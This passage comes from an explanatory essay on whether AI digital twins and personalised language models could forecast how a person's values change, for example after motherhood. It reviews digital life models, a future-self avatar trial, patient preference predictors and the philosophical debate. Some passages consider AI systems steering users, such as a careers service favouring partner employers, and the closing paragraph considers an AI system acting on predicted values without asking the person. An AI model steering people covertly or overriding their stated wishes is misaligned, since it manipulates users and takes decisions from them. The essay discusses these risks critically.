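| Twins that get the direction right for 52 women | 0.96 |
| Twins that get the direction right for 70 women | 0.60 |

Twins that assigned the rises and falls at random, in the correct proportions, would be right about 52 women on average. Their answers would have the right average and spread but would do no better than the forecast of +0.2 for everyone. The twins would need to get the direction right for more than 60 women to beat the best forecast that uses no information about individuals.

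Real answers would be noisier than these. Researchers could reduce the noise by asking each woman several times both before and after the birth. They would also have to choose the dates carefully, because a twin might be right about the first year after the birth but wrong about the fifth. An earlier version of the British study, *How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (2017), found that the effect on women emerged only some time after the birth. Other changes may fade, since *Value incoherence precedes value change* points out that shifts in adults' values can be short-lived and reversible.

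Even if the twins did well, that would not show that they can predict individual effects, because each woman would still have given only one of the two answers. The researchers could get closer by sorting the women according to what their twins predicted. Suppose the twins predicted that motherhood would make family more important to half the women and less important to the other half. Within each half, the researchers would compare the women who had a child with those who did not, adjusting for earlier differences between them. If the mothers placed more importance on family than the childless women in one half and less in the other, the twins would have identified people whom motherhood affects differently. This would be evidence about individual differences, although the researchers would not have observed the effect on any one woman.

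The study would be large but not impossibly expensive. In the British panel, about 12% of the childless women had a first child within two years, so getting 500 new mothers would require starting with about 4,200 childless women. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying 4,200 women would cost roughly $250,000, not counting the later rounds.

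A cheaper version could use existing survey answers. The German panel, which has supplied data for both digital twins and LifeSentence, records births. Researchers could build a twin from the answers someone gave before having a first child and score it on the answers the same person gave afterwards. The model's training text would probably include published averages from such surveys, which would help it predict the typical change. The text would be much less likely to include an individual respondent's answers, so any advantage over the average-change forecast would have to come mainly from the twin's information about that person.

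## What has been proposed and tried for major life choices?

Philosophers have begun to consider how people could use such forecasts when making decisions, although nobody has shown that the forecasts would be accurate. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. A digital life model would simulate many possible futures for one person facing a choice such as whether to have a child, change career or emigrate. Nobody has built one, and the paper describes the concept without giving a technical design.

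### Digital life models

In their view, Ines would need three kinds of information to decide well: how far each possible outcome serves her current values, how likely each outcome is (including the chance that her values will change), and how she would judge each outcome once she was living it. Statistics and other parents' accounts describe other people, and what she imagines may depend on her mood that day.

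A digital life model would try to supply this information with three components. The first is a twin of Ines, which Register and colleagues call an AI SIM, short for "AI simulation of an individual mind". It could draw on interviews, questionnaires, everyday writing and records of her past decisions. The second is a world model of her surroundings, which would combine general knowledge, such as how people's values tend to change after a birth, with details of her situation, such as her relationship, her income and the childcare near her home. The third is a forecasting program that runs the twin through the world model.

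A single run for Ines might go like this:

1. The program starts with her twin and her present circumstances, and adds a daughter born when Ines is 35.
2. It picks a plausible next event, such as the local nursery running out of places.
3. It changes the twin in response, perhaps by giving work a lower priority.
4. The twin makes a choice, such as going part-time, which changes the simulated circumstances.
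5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has covered many years.

The program would do this hundreds of times with different events, and run another set in which Ines has no child. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates how often something happens by repeating a partly random process many times. Policymakers already use a similar but simpler program, LifePaths from Statistics Canada, which simulates the education, jobs, marriages and health of invented people to forecast what will happen to a population. A digital life model would add the psychology of one real person.

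The program would group similar biographies together so that Ines would not have to read hundreds of them. Suppose that, of 400 runs in which she has a child, 180 end with her content working part-time, 140 with her back on full shifts, and 80 with her regretting that she gave up nursing. She would see three futures, with likelihoods of roughly 45%, 35% and 20%. Each would come with a story told by the Ines who lives it and an explanation of how that life relates to her present priorities.

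Register and colleagues compare these likelihoods to a weather forecast. A 70% chance of rain can be a good forecast even if the day stays dry, as long as it rains on about 70% of the days given that figure. But a life model could pass this test without using any information about Ines. If 45% of all new mothers end up working part-time and content with it, giving every new mother a figure of 45% would be accurate in the same sense. A test of a personalised forecast would also have to check whether the women given higher figures were more likely to end up that way.

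The forecasts would inform Ines's decision, but she would still make it herself. She could ask whether she recognises her predicted values as a development of who she is now. Register and colleagues contrast joining a cult with having carefully supervised psychedelic treatment for severe depression. Someone who rejects a cult's values has good reason not to join, even if membership would make them happy. Someone considering the treatment may also expect their outlook to change, but they might welcome the change. A story told as if she had already made the choice could help Ines work out which case hers resembles.

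### Obstacles to building one

Step 3, in which the twin's values change, is probably the hardest to get right. Register and colleagues acknowledge that modeling how values change in response to new experiences is difficult, and that a model that can't do this won't produce reliable forecasts. They cite evidence that twins are feasible, including Park and colleagues' interview study, but most of it concerns what people say now. The tests of simulated change described earlier are not encouraging, because twins tended to exaggerate the effects of experiments and simulated people changed their minds too often.

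There is also a problem with the data developers could use to teach a model about change. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that people often can't foresee how they will feel in a new situation. A model trained or checked on people's guesses about their own future preferences may therefore reproduce their mistakes. Wilkinson and colleagues propose using records of what similar people expected and how they actually responded. Developers would still have to decide who counts as similar to Ines. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* also suggests testing the models first on reactions to lower-stakes events, such as exam results or minor health news. Those tests would be quick and cheap, but a model could pass them and still be wrong about parenthood.

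Other obstacles would remain even with better data. Small differences early in a life can lead to very different outcomes later. Register and colleagues doubt that a model could detect a hidden susceptibility to schizophrenia or predict a spiritual experience. People can also decide to change how they respond to events, and may do so because of a forecast. The outcome of choosing a partner is especially hard to forecast because it depends on two people, so Register and colleagues would use the model there only to identify possible sources of strain. They recommend starting with career and educational choices.

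They argue that the forecasts could be useful without being very accurate, since people already make these choices under deep uncertainty. But the forecasts would help only if they were better than what people would otherwise rely on. A vivid but mistaken story about life as a mother could leave Ines worse informed than if she had accepted that she didn't know. Register and colleagues acknowledge that fluent stories could make misleading information more persuasive.

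### A trial of conversations with future selves

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues built a much simpler system and tested its influence on 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each participant named a decision they were unsure about and expected to make in the next year, gave two options (A and B), and said which they preferred. Most of the decisions were about education, careers or moving, and only six were about relationships or family.

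Participants then described the career, family life, finances and outlook they hoped to have in 30 years, and uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used their answers to write "future memories" for an older self who had chosen a particular option. Other programs aged the face in the photograph, animated it and copied the voice. Participants talked to the resulting avatar for about seven to ten minutes and could ask about its career, relationships and regrets.

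Poonsiriwong and colleagues deliberately had the model describe how each option could turn out well. Each avatar therefore presented an optimistic version of one path, built largely from the participant's own hopes, rather than a forecast of the most likely outcome. The researchers say this themselves and describe the avatars as aids to imagination.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The 37 people in the control group thought about their decision in their usual way and moved on when they were ready. The other groups met one, two or three avatars. For each participant who met three, the model invented a new option, C, to suit that person's goals. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering who also loved teaching might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering.

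| Avatars | People | Change measured | Avatar group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | 39 | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | 38 | Switched to either A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | 40 | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

(The paper also gives the control group's rate of switching to B as 2.7%.)

The evidence that a single avatar pulls people towards its option is weak. The abstract calls the effect significant, but the p-values were 0.068 and 0.054, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For option A, the difference was between seven people and three. The results for two and three avatars were statistically significant, but the avatars may not have caused the whole difference. People who met them had to spend at least seven minutes on their decision, while the control group could stop at any time and received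 no suggestion of a new option. A written suggestion with no face or voice might have persuaded just as many people to choose C, but the trial had no group to test this.

The avatars seem to have affected what people chose more than how they felt about choosing. Participants in every group, including the control group, felt closer to their future selves afterwards. The groups did not differ clearly in how much that feeling, conflict over the decision or sense of control changed. Participants rated the avatars' reasoning and accounts of a meaningful life as more valuable than their realistic appearance.

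The trial measured how the simulations influenced the people choosing, but did not test whether the simulated lives were accurate. Participants rated how accurate the avatars seemed, but a 22-year-old cannot check a description of herself at 52. The researchers also asked participants only immediately afterwards, and only about what they intended to do. Those who changed their choice reported weaker intentions to follow through, so some may well have changed back.

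### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

A related proposal concerns patients who can't make their own medical decisions, such as those in a coma. Doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives find this stressful, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review in which relatives were wrong about the patient's wishes in a third or more of cases.

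The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate a patient's wishes based on facts such as age, sex and illness. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on data about the individual, such as emails, medical records and interview answers. The model would help most with patients whose wishes are unusual for their group. It might also predict wishes in situations the surveys didn't cover.

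This task is in one respect easier than forecasting Ines's values as a mother. The aim is to find out what patients valued when they could last decide for themselves, which doesn't require simulating a life. But the patients may never have faced anything like their present illness, so what they said about it in advance may be a poor guide to what they would want now that they have it.

The best evidence so far comes from a simpler system that doesn't use a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The study tested one model with demographic facts, one with information likely to be in medical records, and one with richer personal information. All three were more accurate than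 the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. Always predicting the more common answer might have scored nearly as well, depending on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they have not yet finished or tested their own language-model predictor. They suggest that such a predictor could do much better than relatives if it reached the 85% accuracy reported for Park and colleagues' first interview twins. But that figure is normalised, and the twins matched about 69% of people's answers. Relatives achieve close to 69%, although the questions were so different that the comparison is weak evidence about medical decisions.

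Researchers can't usually check a prediction with the patient, so they ask healthy people about imagined illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions. This shows whether the system or a relative better predicts a stated attitude, but not whether the person would have said the same when actually ill.

Critics also doubt that a personalised model would draw on the right information. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that producing text in a patient's style differs from predicting the patient's medical choices. The prediction is well grounded if the patient's record contains something relevant, such as remarks about treatment, risk or religion. Earp and colleagues imagine a man who wrote in an email, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Most people's emails probably contain nothing so useful. Without such evidence,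 the model may simply predict the most common view, as other critics have warned. Earp and colleagues see this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. In the mega-study, however, fine-tuning made the twins differ more from one another without making them more like the people they represented.

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Villiger makes the more general objection that personal data only place someone in a narrower group. A model might have data on how often Ines watches videos of babies, for example, but it could use them to predict how much she would value parenthood only with a general rule linking the two. That rule would have to be based on other people, because Ines has never been a parent. The prediction could still be accurate, since doctors forecast the course of a disease in much the same way. But the reliance on other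 people matters if a decision should rest on the person's own values, a question the next section discusses.

A prediction also lacks the authority of a decision the patient has made. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* distinguishes preferences that someone has thought about and authorised others to act on from reconstructions of what they probably want. Earp and colleagues would use the predictions only as one source of information, alongside relatives and doctors. They also welcome the suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive (a statement of a person's wishes about future treatment), which the person would correct and approve while still well. This would largely meet the objection for people who do so.

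It is also unclear what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it, as when someone with a morbid fear of needles would have rejected an intravenous drug. This is a small case of value extrapolation, because the model has to predict what the person would want without the fear. Such predictions are harder to check, since a correct one would differ from what the person said.

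Wilkinson and colleagues consider using predictions of children's future preferences in medical decisions. They describe Hannah, a 12-year-old who refuses a heart transplant she needs to survive. In the real case that inspired the example, the girl later changed her mind, had the operation and was glad of it at 18. If doctors could have predicted that, they might have had a reason to override her refusal. But doctors respect a competent adult's refusal even when the adult is likely to regret it, which some call a "right to be wrong". Wilkinson and colleagues therefore think the case for using such predictions is strongest for children who can't yet decide for themselves but will be able to later. The evidence would be lopsided, though, because children who refused treatment and died could never say whether they regretted it.

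### Advisers that follow changing values

A personalised model could also advise people while they can still respond to it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a moral adviser, a language model personalised with someone's past and present data, that would help that person see what they value and how their values are shifting. The proposal assumes, as Register and colleagues put it, that records of people's past behaviour and decisions can reveal important parts of their values.

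Ines's extra shifts could reflect several different priorities, and a change in her behaviour would be just as hard to interpret. If she began refusing every extra shift, an adviser that weighted her whole record equally would treat the refusals as a lapse, while one that gave more weight to recent data would treat them as a new value. Either adviser could ask her which it was, though.

People may sometimes have no settled preference for an adviser to find. Villiger discusses choices in which neither option is better but the two are too different to count as equal, such as becoming a doctor or a philosopher. People can then commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason to prefer it. Talking to a language model might help them find a reason they are willing to adopt. But someone who commits to medicine will afterwards behave like someone who had always preferred it. A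 model that infers values from behaviour can't distinguish the two, so it might present an open choice as one that the person's values had already determined.

An adviser built from Ines's past might also encourage her to remain the person she has been. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger has argued against personalised moral advisers. Register and colleagues reply to concerns about such systems by stressing that nobody has to defer to the advice. They propose that a system emphasise uncertainty, set out trade-offs without settling them, and prompt people to reflect for themselves.

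### Influence on the person choosing

All these systems could steer the people who use them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that produces its most vivid future selves for jobs at employers it has deals with. Users might not notice the influence, because it would come from a character with their own face and voice. Steering can also be unintended. Register and colleagues warn that the training data may favour conventional lives, with steady careers and traditional families, and so make other choices look less attractive.

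Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing people several futures by default, stating clearly that these are not predictions, and letting people correct anything that seems wrong. These precautions are sensible, but even a balanced presentation can influence people. In the trial, the group who met avatars for both options switched more than three times as often as the control group. Someone also has to decide which futures to show and how happy to make them. If every avatar describes a success, people learn nothing about how likely each path is to fail.

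A forecast may also come true because people believe it. Suppose a system tells 100 women that they will probably go part-time after having a child. Fifty would have done so anyway, and another 20 do so because the forecast made it seem inevitable. The forecast then looks right for 70 of them. Villiger describes a similar problem with film recommendations, where a service can make its recommendations more accurate by changing viewers' tastes to match them. Other people may rebel against a forecast and make it false.

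Register and colleagues would address this by presenting each future as something the person may or may not choose to pursue, and by pointing out decisions that could change it. This might make people less fatalistic, but it wouldn't show how much of a forecast's accuracy came from the person having seen it. Researchers could measure that by withholding some forecasts until after the event and comparing their accuracy with that of forecasts people had seen.

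The choice itself can have a similar effect, even if nobody sees a forecast. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences "self-reinforcing" when people come to prefer whatever they chose, and "self-negating" when they come to wish they had chosen differently. If Ines would be glad to have had a child and equally glad not to have had one, an accurate forecast of her later approval would support both options.

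Privacy is a more practical difficulty, because a detailed twin needs intimate information about someone's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Earp and colleagues reply that people can consent in advance to particular uses of their data, and that an open model can run on a local computer without sending the data to anyone. Running the model locally would keep Ines's data from a company, but her emails and interview also contain information about her father, partner and manager, who may not have agreed to its use. Register and colleagues expect large companies to build most digital life models unless others organise to support local and open versions, and they regard development by large companies as the most dangerous route.

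The name "digital twin" may encourage people to trust these systems too much. In engineering, where the term comes from, a digital twin is usually a model of a particular machine, updated with measurements from that machine. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, criticise its use for language models that companies market as faithful copies of someone's identity, personality and values. No comparable sensors measure a person's values, and a twin built from an interview doesn't update as the person changes.

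Some researchers have responded by changing the vocabulary. Register and colleagues use "AI SIM" because it describes a simulation and doesn't imply a copy. In *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen propose a scale from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, so that a system's name could reflect what it can do. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues prefer "digital duplicates". They describe the systems as approximations, but the name seems to imply at least as close a likeness as "twin". A more modest name would help, but probably not much if the system still speaks in the user's voice and introduces itself as the user 30 years from now.

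## Would an accurate forecast supply what living through the experience supplies?

Suppose researchers built twins before the event, the twins predicted accurately, and Ines had good reason to trust hers. The twin predicts that if she has a child at 35, she will say at 37 that family comes first and that she is glad she became a mother. If the twin is right, Ines knows in advance only what she will later say. She might also hope to know what being a mother is like, and to have a reason to treat her later values as her true ones, or as better than those she has now. Philosophers disagree about how much the report is worth without that knowledge and that reason.

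### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from standard decision theory. To choose rationally, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and picks the option with the highest total. The values can be rough, but Paul argues that people who decide whether to have a first child by asking what it would be like for them cannot assign even rough values.

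Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything science can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, so she doesn't know what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what joy at the sight of red is like or how intense it would be.

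Paul thinks Ines is in Mary's position and that other parents' accounts don't help her enough, for a reason Paul takes from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite learns little from hearing that it resembles Marmite, unless they have tasted Marmite. Calling the taste "delicious" doesn't convey how good it is either. If Ines gives motherhood a value anyway and it proves correct, she has made a lucky guess. She would also be guessing if she decided against a child because of what she imagines motherhood to be like.

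A woman who decides by statistics avoids the problem by leaving her own expectations out. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because the figures show that parents are, on average, less satisfied. If the figures showed the opposite, Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, would have a child. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because neither woman considers her own feelings about having children.

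A forecast made for Ines personally differs from both testimony and averages, and Paul discusses a similar case. She writes that you could use decision theory after all if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child first and told you what value to give the experience. In a footnote, she adds that the duplicate's account probably still wouldn't teach you what the experience is like. She sets the example aside as science fiction, but an accurate twin would give Ines much the same information.

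This concession is where her argument is weakest as an objection to forecasts. It means Ines could learn how much she would value motherhood without learning what it is like. But in another footnote, Paul suspects that even much better evidence about who does well as a parent would be of limited help, because people would need to know which group they belong to, and that takes self-knowledge they don't have before the experience. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could build an accurate twin, but it doesn't show that the forecast would be useless if someone did.

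### Treating one's own values as uncertain

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that rational choice requires only information about how much one will value an outcome. People often choose without knowing how the world will turn out, and he proposes that they treat uncertainty about their own future values the same way.

In his example, 30% of parents give parenthood a value of −12, 60% give it 3, and 10% give it 10. Someone with no other information could calculate:

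expected value = 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 on the same scale, these figures slightly favour it. Now suppose Ines's twin puts her own chances at 10%, 70% and 20%. The expected value rises to 2.9, which gives her a reason to have a child, although she knows no more than before about what it would be like.

Paul replies that a person who chooses this way is alienated from the decision, because data about other people have replaced her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he would use the statistics as evidence about his own values. Following the majority on a moral question is different, because it gives him no evidence about what he himself thinks is right.

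His answer also applies to Villiger's point that a twin can connect Ines's past to motherhood only through what happened to other people. Evidence from other people can still be evidence about her. The decision would rest on someone else's values only if she gave their preferences priority over her own. However, Paul is right that something would be missing, because Ines could say that she expected to value motherhood highly but not what she expected to value about it.

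Pettigrew also discusses an objection from the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks that important decisions should rest on knowledge, and that a percentage from one group doesn't give a person knowledge about herself. Ines is a parent-to-be, but she is also a nurse and a Spaniard, and the percentages may differ for each group. Pettigrew replies that people can take this uncertainty into account. If he thinks his anxious temperament would affect how much he valued being a parent, he can adjust his estimate without exact figures for anxious parents. A good twin would make many such adjustments at once. Moss's standard also seems too strict, because a doctor couldn't rely on a trial in which 98% of patients recovered if the figure might differ for patients like the one she is treating.

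Pettigrew says that Paul and Moss both accept statistics as a basis for trivial choices, such as which unfamiliar spread to put on toast. They therefore disagree with him about whether a momentous choice needs a different kind of evidence or only more of the same kind. Kauppinen argues in *What's So Great About Experience?* that other goods, such as achievement, matter much more than experience in major choices. If so, a forecast of how Ines's life would go might be more useful to her than knowing what it would feel like.

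Pettigrew's reply is weakest in treating −12, 3 and 10 as numbers on Ines's current scale. If having a child changes what she cares about, the later number reflects different standards from the ones she has now.

### When the experience changes the judge

In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy illustrate this problem with an imaginary experiment. Researchers ask students how they feel about becoming vampires, then have a vampire bite a random half. The bitten students all report richer lives and a new sense of meaning, and none wants to go back. The other students' views stay the same. The bite replaced the bitten students' preferences, so their reports are not evidence that they had secretly wanted to be vampires.

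That is obvious only because everyone knows what a vampire's bite does. In a more realistic version, the researchers assign half the students to an introductory economics course, and many of them become more selfish. The experiment can show that the course caused the change, but not whether it gave the students new preferences or helped them act on ones they already had, because their answers would be the same either way.

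Asking the students doesn't settle the matter. Those who say the course taught them to think clearly may have been indoctrinated, and those who say it changed them may just be embarrassed by their earlier views. Measuring everyone's selfishness beforehand would give a more precise estimate of the effect, but it wouldn't show how it came about.

The same doubt would apply to Ines. Suppose that she could rate how good each life would be for her, from 0 to 10, and that her twin correctly predicted her later ratings:

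| Who is judging | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 4 | 7 |
| Ines at 37, as a mother | 9 | 3 |
| Ines at 37, childless | 4 | 7 |

Having a child would be a loss of three points by her present standards (from 7 to 4) and a gain of six by her later standards (from 3 to 9). The two-point difference between her rating now (7) and her rating as a mother (9) doesn't measure the change by either standard.

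If Ines would only learn from becoming a mother that she had misjudged motherhood, her present rating of 4 is a mistake and her later 9 corrects it. If becoming a mother would instead replace what she cares about, neither rating corrects the other. A perfect twin would predict the same ratings in both cases, so an accurate forecast alone can't give her a reason to treat her later values as the true ones.

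Paul and Healy also make the stronger claim that if an experience replaces people's core preferences, those who have had it are in effect a new population psychologically, so the control group is no longer a proper comparison. This seems to be the weakest part of their argument. If the groups were alike to begin with, the women who remained childless still show how the mothers would have answered without a child, which is all researchers need to estimate the effect of motherhood on those answers. The comparison's only limit is that it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

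Their argument is also weaker when an experience changes only some of a person's values. The new mothers in the British study, for example, became only slightly more traditional on average. A woman who changes that little still shares many standards with her earlier self and can use them to judge both lives.

### Giving each self a share in the decision

Pettigrew has a proposal for choices in which present and future values conflict. He compares a person to an organisation made up of past, present and future selves. The present self is its chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all. Ines would use her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but a weighted average of the different selves' values. If she could be certain how each life would go, the calculation would be:

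value of a life = sum of (each self's weight × the value that self gives to that life)

The weights add up to 1, and only the future selves who would exist in that life count. When several outcomes are possible, Ines multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results.

If we leave out her past selves for simplicity, and Ines gives her present and future selves equal weight, life with a child scores 6.5 (the average of 4 and 9) and life without one scores 7. Life with a child scores higher if she gives her future self more than 60% of the weight.

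According to Pettigrew, the weights may depend on how closely connected the selves are. He considers whether one made sacrifices that benefited the other, how many memories and beliefs they share, and how similar their values are. Ines the mother might get less weight than Ines the childless 37-year-old if the weights depend on similarity of values, because the mother's values would have moved further from Ines's present ones.

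An accurate forecast could provide the later ratings and their probabilities for this calculation, and show how far Ines's values would move. But it could not show how much similarity between selves ought to matter, or whether a mother's 9 and a childless woman's 7 are on the same scale. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the difficulty of comparing values between selves, and survey answers don't remove it.

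His proposal also affects what Ines should ask her twin. "Will I be glad I did it?" is a poor question because her preferences in the table are self-reinforcing, so she would be glad of whichever choice she made. Of the later ratings, Pettigrew's calculation counts only the 9 and the 7, which each future self gives to the life she actually has.

One of his examples shows that later gladness can mislead. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about 40. A child conceived three months later would not have this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she is glad she didn't wait. But she would value a child conceived later just as much, so her present preference for a child without the risk should decide.

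Later approval can mislead other people too. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew describes Paul and Sunstein's concern about judging a nudge by whether the person approves of it afterwards. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, they may approve only because of that change.

Pettigrew's approach is weakest in explaining why a self who would exist only because of a choice should influence that choice. In the vampire case, the approach could give some weight to the contented vampire's opinion. That weight might be small, since the vampire has little in common with the student, but it could still settle a close decision.

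Counting only present values can also lead to poor choices. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is 90 if he pays £50 now. He would love the rides today but probably won't at 90, yet buying the trip could be the right choice under a rule that ignored his future values.

### Working towards a value

Paul's argument concerns a single decision and its results. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes people who acquire a value gradually by working towards it, which she calls aspiration. People who want to love classical music but don't yet may arrange to meet a friend at a concert so that they can't back out, then pinch themselves to stay awake. They have only an inkling of what is good about the music, and the value they are trying to grasp is also their reason for going. On Callard's account, the full justification for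 their efforts comes only at the end, and the standard they should meet now is set by the people they hope to become.

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve a value they already have. Callard's example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism to be a good guest to her relatives in Hungary, since she knew in advance what she would gain. Her example of aspiration is her doctorate in classics. When she began it, she could have said only that she wanted something like "a fulfilling life".

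A forecast suits self-cultivation, since the person has a goal and needs to know whether the plan will achieve it. It is less useful to someone who aspires to a value. A patient who only wants to be cured can leave medical knowledge to a doctor, but people who aspire to a value can't leave the understanding of it to a teacher, because that understanding is what they are trying to acquire. A twin could guide Ines as a teacher might, but she would still have to understand the value herself.

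A predicted answer also covers only part of what Callard means by valuing. She follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who says that to value something is to believe it is good, to be emotionally sensitive to it, to see it as a reason for acting, and to regard all of this as warranted. The prediction that Ines will strongly agree that family comes first covers little more than the belief. A better twin might predict her feelings and actions as well, but Ines could read that she will feel a certain way without having the feeling or seeing why it is warranted.

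The forecast may also omit how she came to hold the value. Suppose a pill could give Ines overnight every attitude she would otherwise have developed over two years of caring for a daughter. Her answers would be the same either way, but the pill would have changed her, whereas a person who aspires changes herself in response to reasons she gradually comes to understand. The stories from a digital life model could describe this process and might help Ines see whether she wanted to begin it, but she would still have to go through it herself. Chang's *Transformative Choices* describes another way people might change themselves, in which the choice itself transforms a person, rather than an experience that follows it. Even with a forecast, Ines would have to make that choice herself.

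On Callard's account, a predicted end state leaves out much of what would justify it, but the account has a serious weakness. In her 2017 essay, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, which is what Ines would need to find out. An economics student may work hard to acquire a selfish outlook and then look back on his earlier self much as a music lover looks back on hers. Both would approve of how they had changed, so their approval can't show which of them has made progress.

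Not all changes in a parent's values result from aspiration. If a woman becomes more traditional because she can't get a nursery place for her child, the change may simply be something that happened to her. People who aspire can also fail. Callard calls her own career in classics "brief and doomed", so she never became the classicist whose understanding could fully justify the attempt. An accurate forecast might have helped her before she enrolled, even though it could not have given her what she came to see in the texts.

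### What value extrapolation needs

Some versions of value extrapolation need little more than accurate predictions. Fred, who asked for the wrong box, wants the diamond throughout and only needs to know where it is. In Pettigrew's example, Giang's values would change, but in a way he already wants. He cares about being serious in everything, would like to care slightly less, and thinks spending time with his friend Gail would help. This fits Yudkowsky's idea of being "more the people we wished we were". Giang already has a standard for judging the result, so he could learn from a correct prediction of his later attitudes whether the plan would work.

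If extrapolation means weighing Ines's present values against her future ones, as Pettigrew proposes, it requires predictions for both futures, along with a common scale and weights, which someone has to justify on other grounds. It doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what motherhood is like.

Ideal-advisor theories need more, because the advisor must fully understand the lives open to Ines. Neither Ines nor the model needs that understanding, since the model only has to predict the advice. However, the mother Ines would become is not such an advisor, because she would know motherhood from experience but could only imagine being childless at 37. A twin that perfectly predicted what this mother would say might therefore be wrong about what the advisor would say. Researchers could not check its prediction of the advisor's advice, because no fully informed Ines will ever exist for them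 to ask.

The most demanding versions treat the extrapolated values as the ones Ines really holds, or ought to hold. An accurate report can't establish this, because the contented vampires would also give favourable reports. Ines as a mother may well understand something that the childless Ines cannot, but a new member of a cult could make the same claim. The claim needs support from something other than the later self's confidence, such as standards that both selves accept, or evidence that the change came from learning rather than exhaustion or pressure.

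How much support a forecast needs depends on how people use it. If Ines receives it as advice, she can consider whether she wants to become the person it describes. If a doctor or an AI system acts on it without asking her, they must judge that her predicted values should override her present ones, and the forecast cannot supply that judgement.
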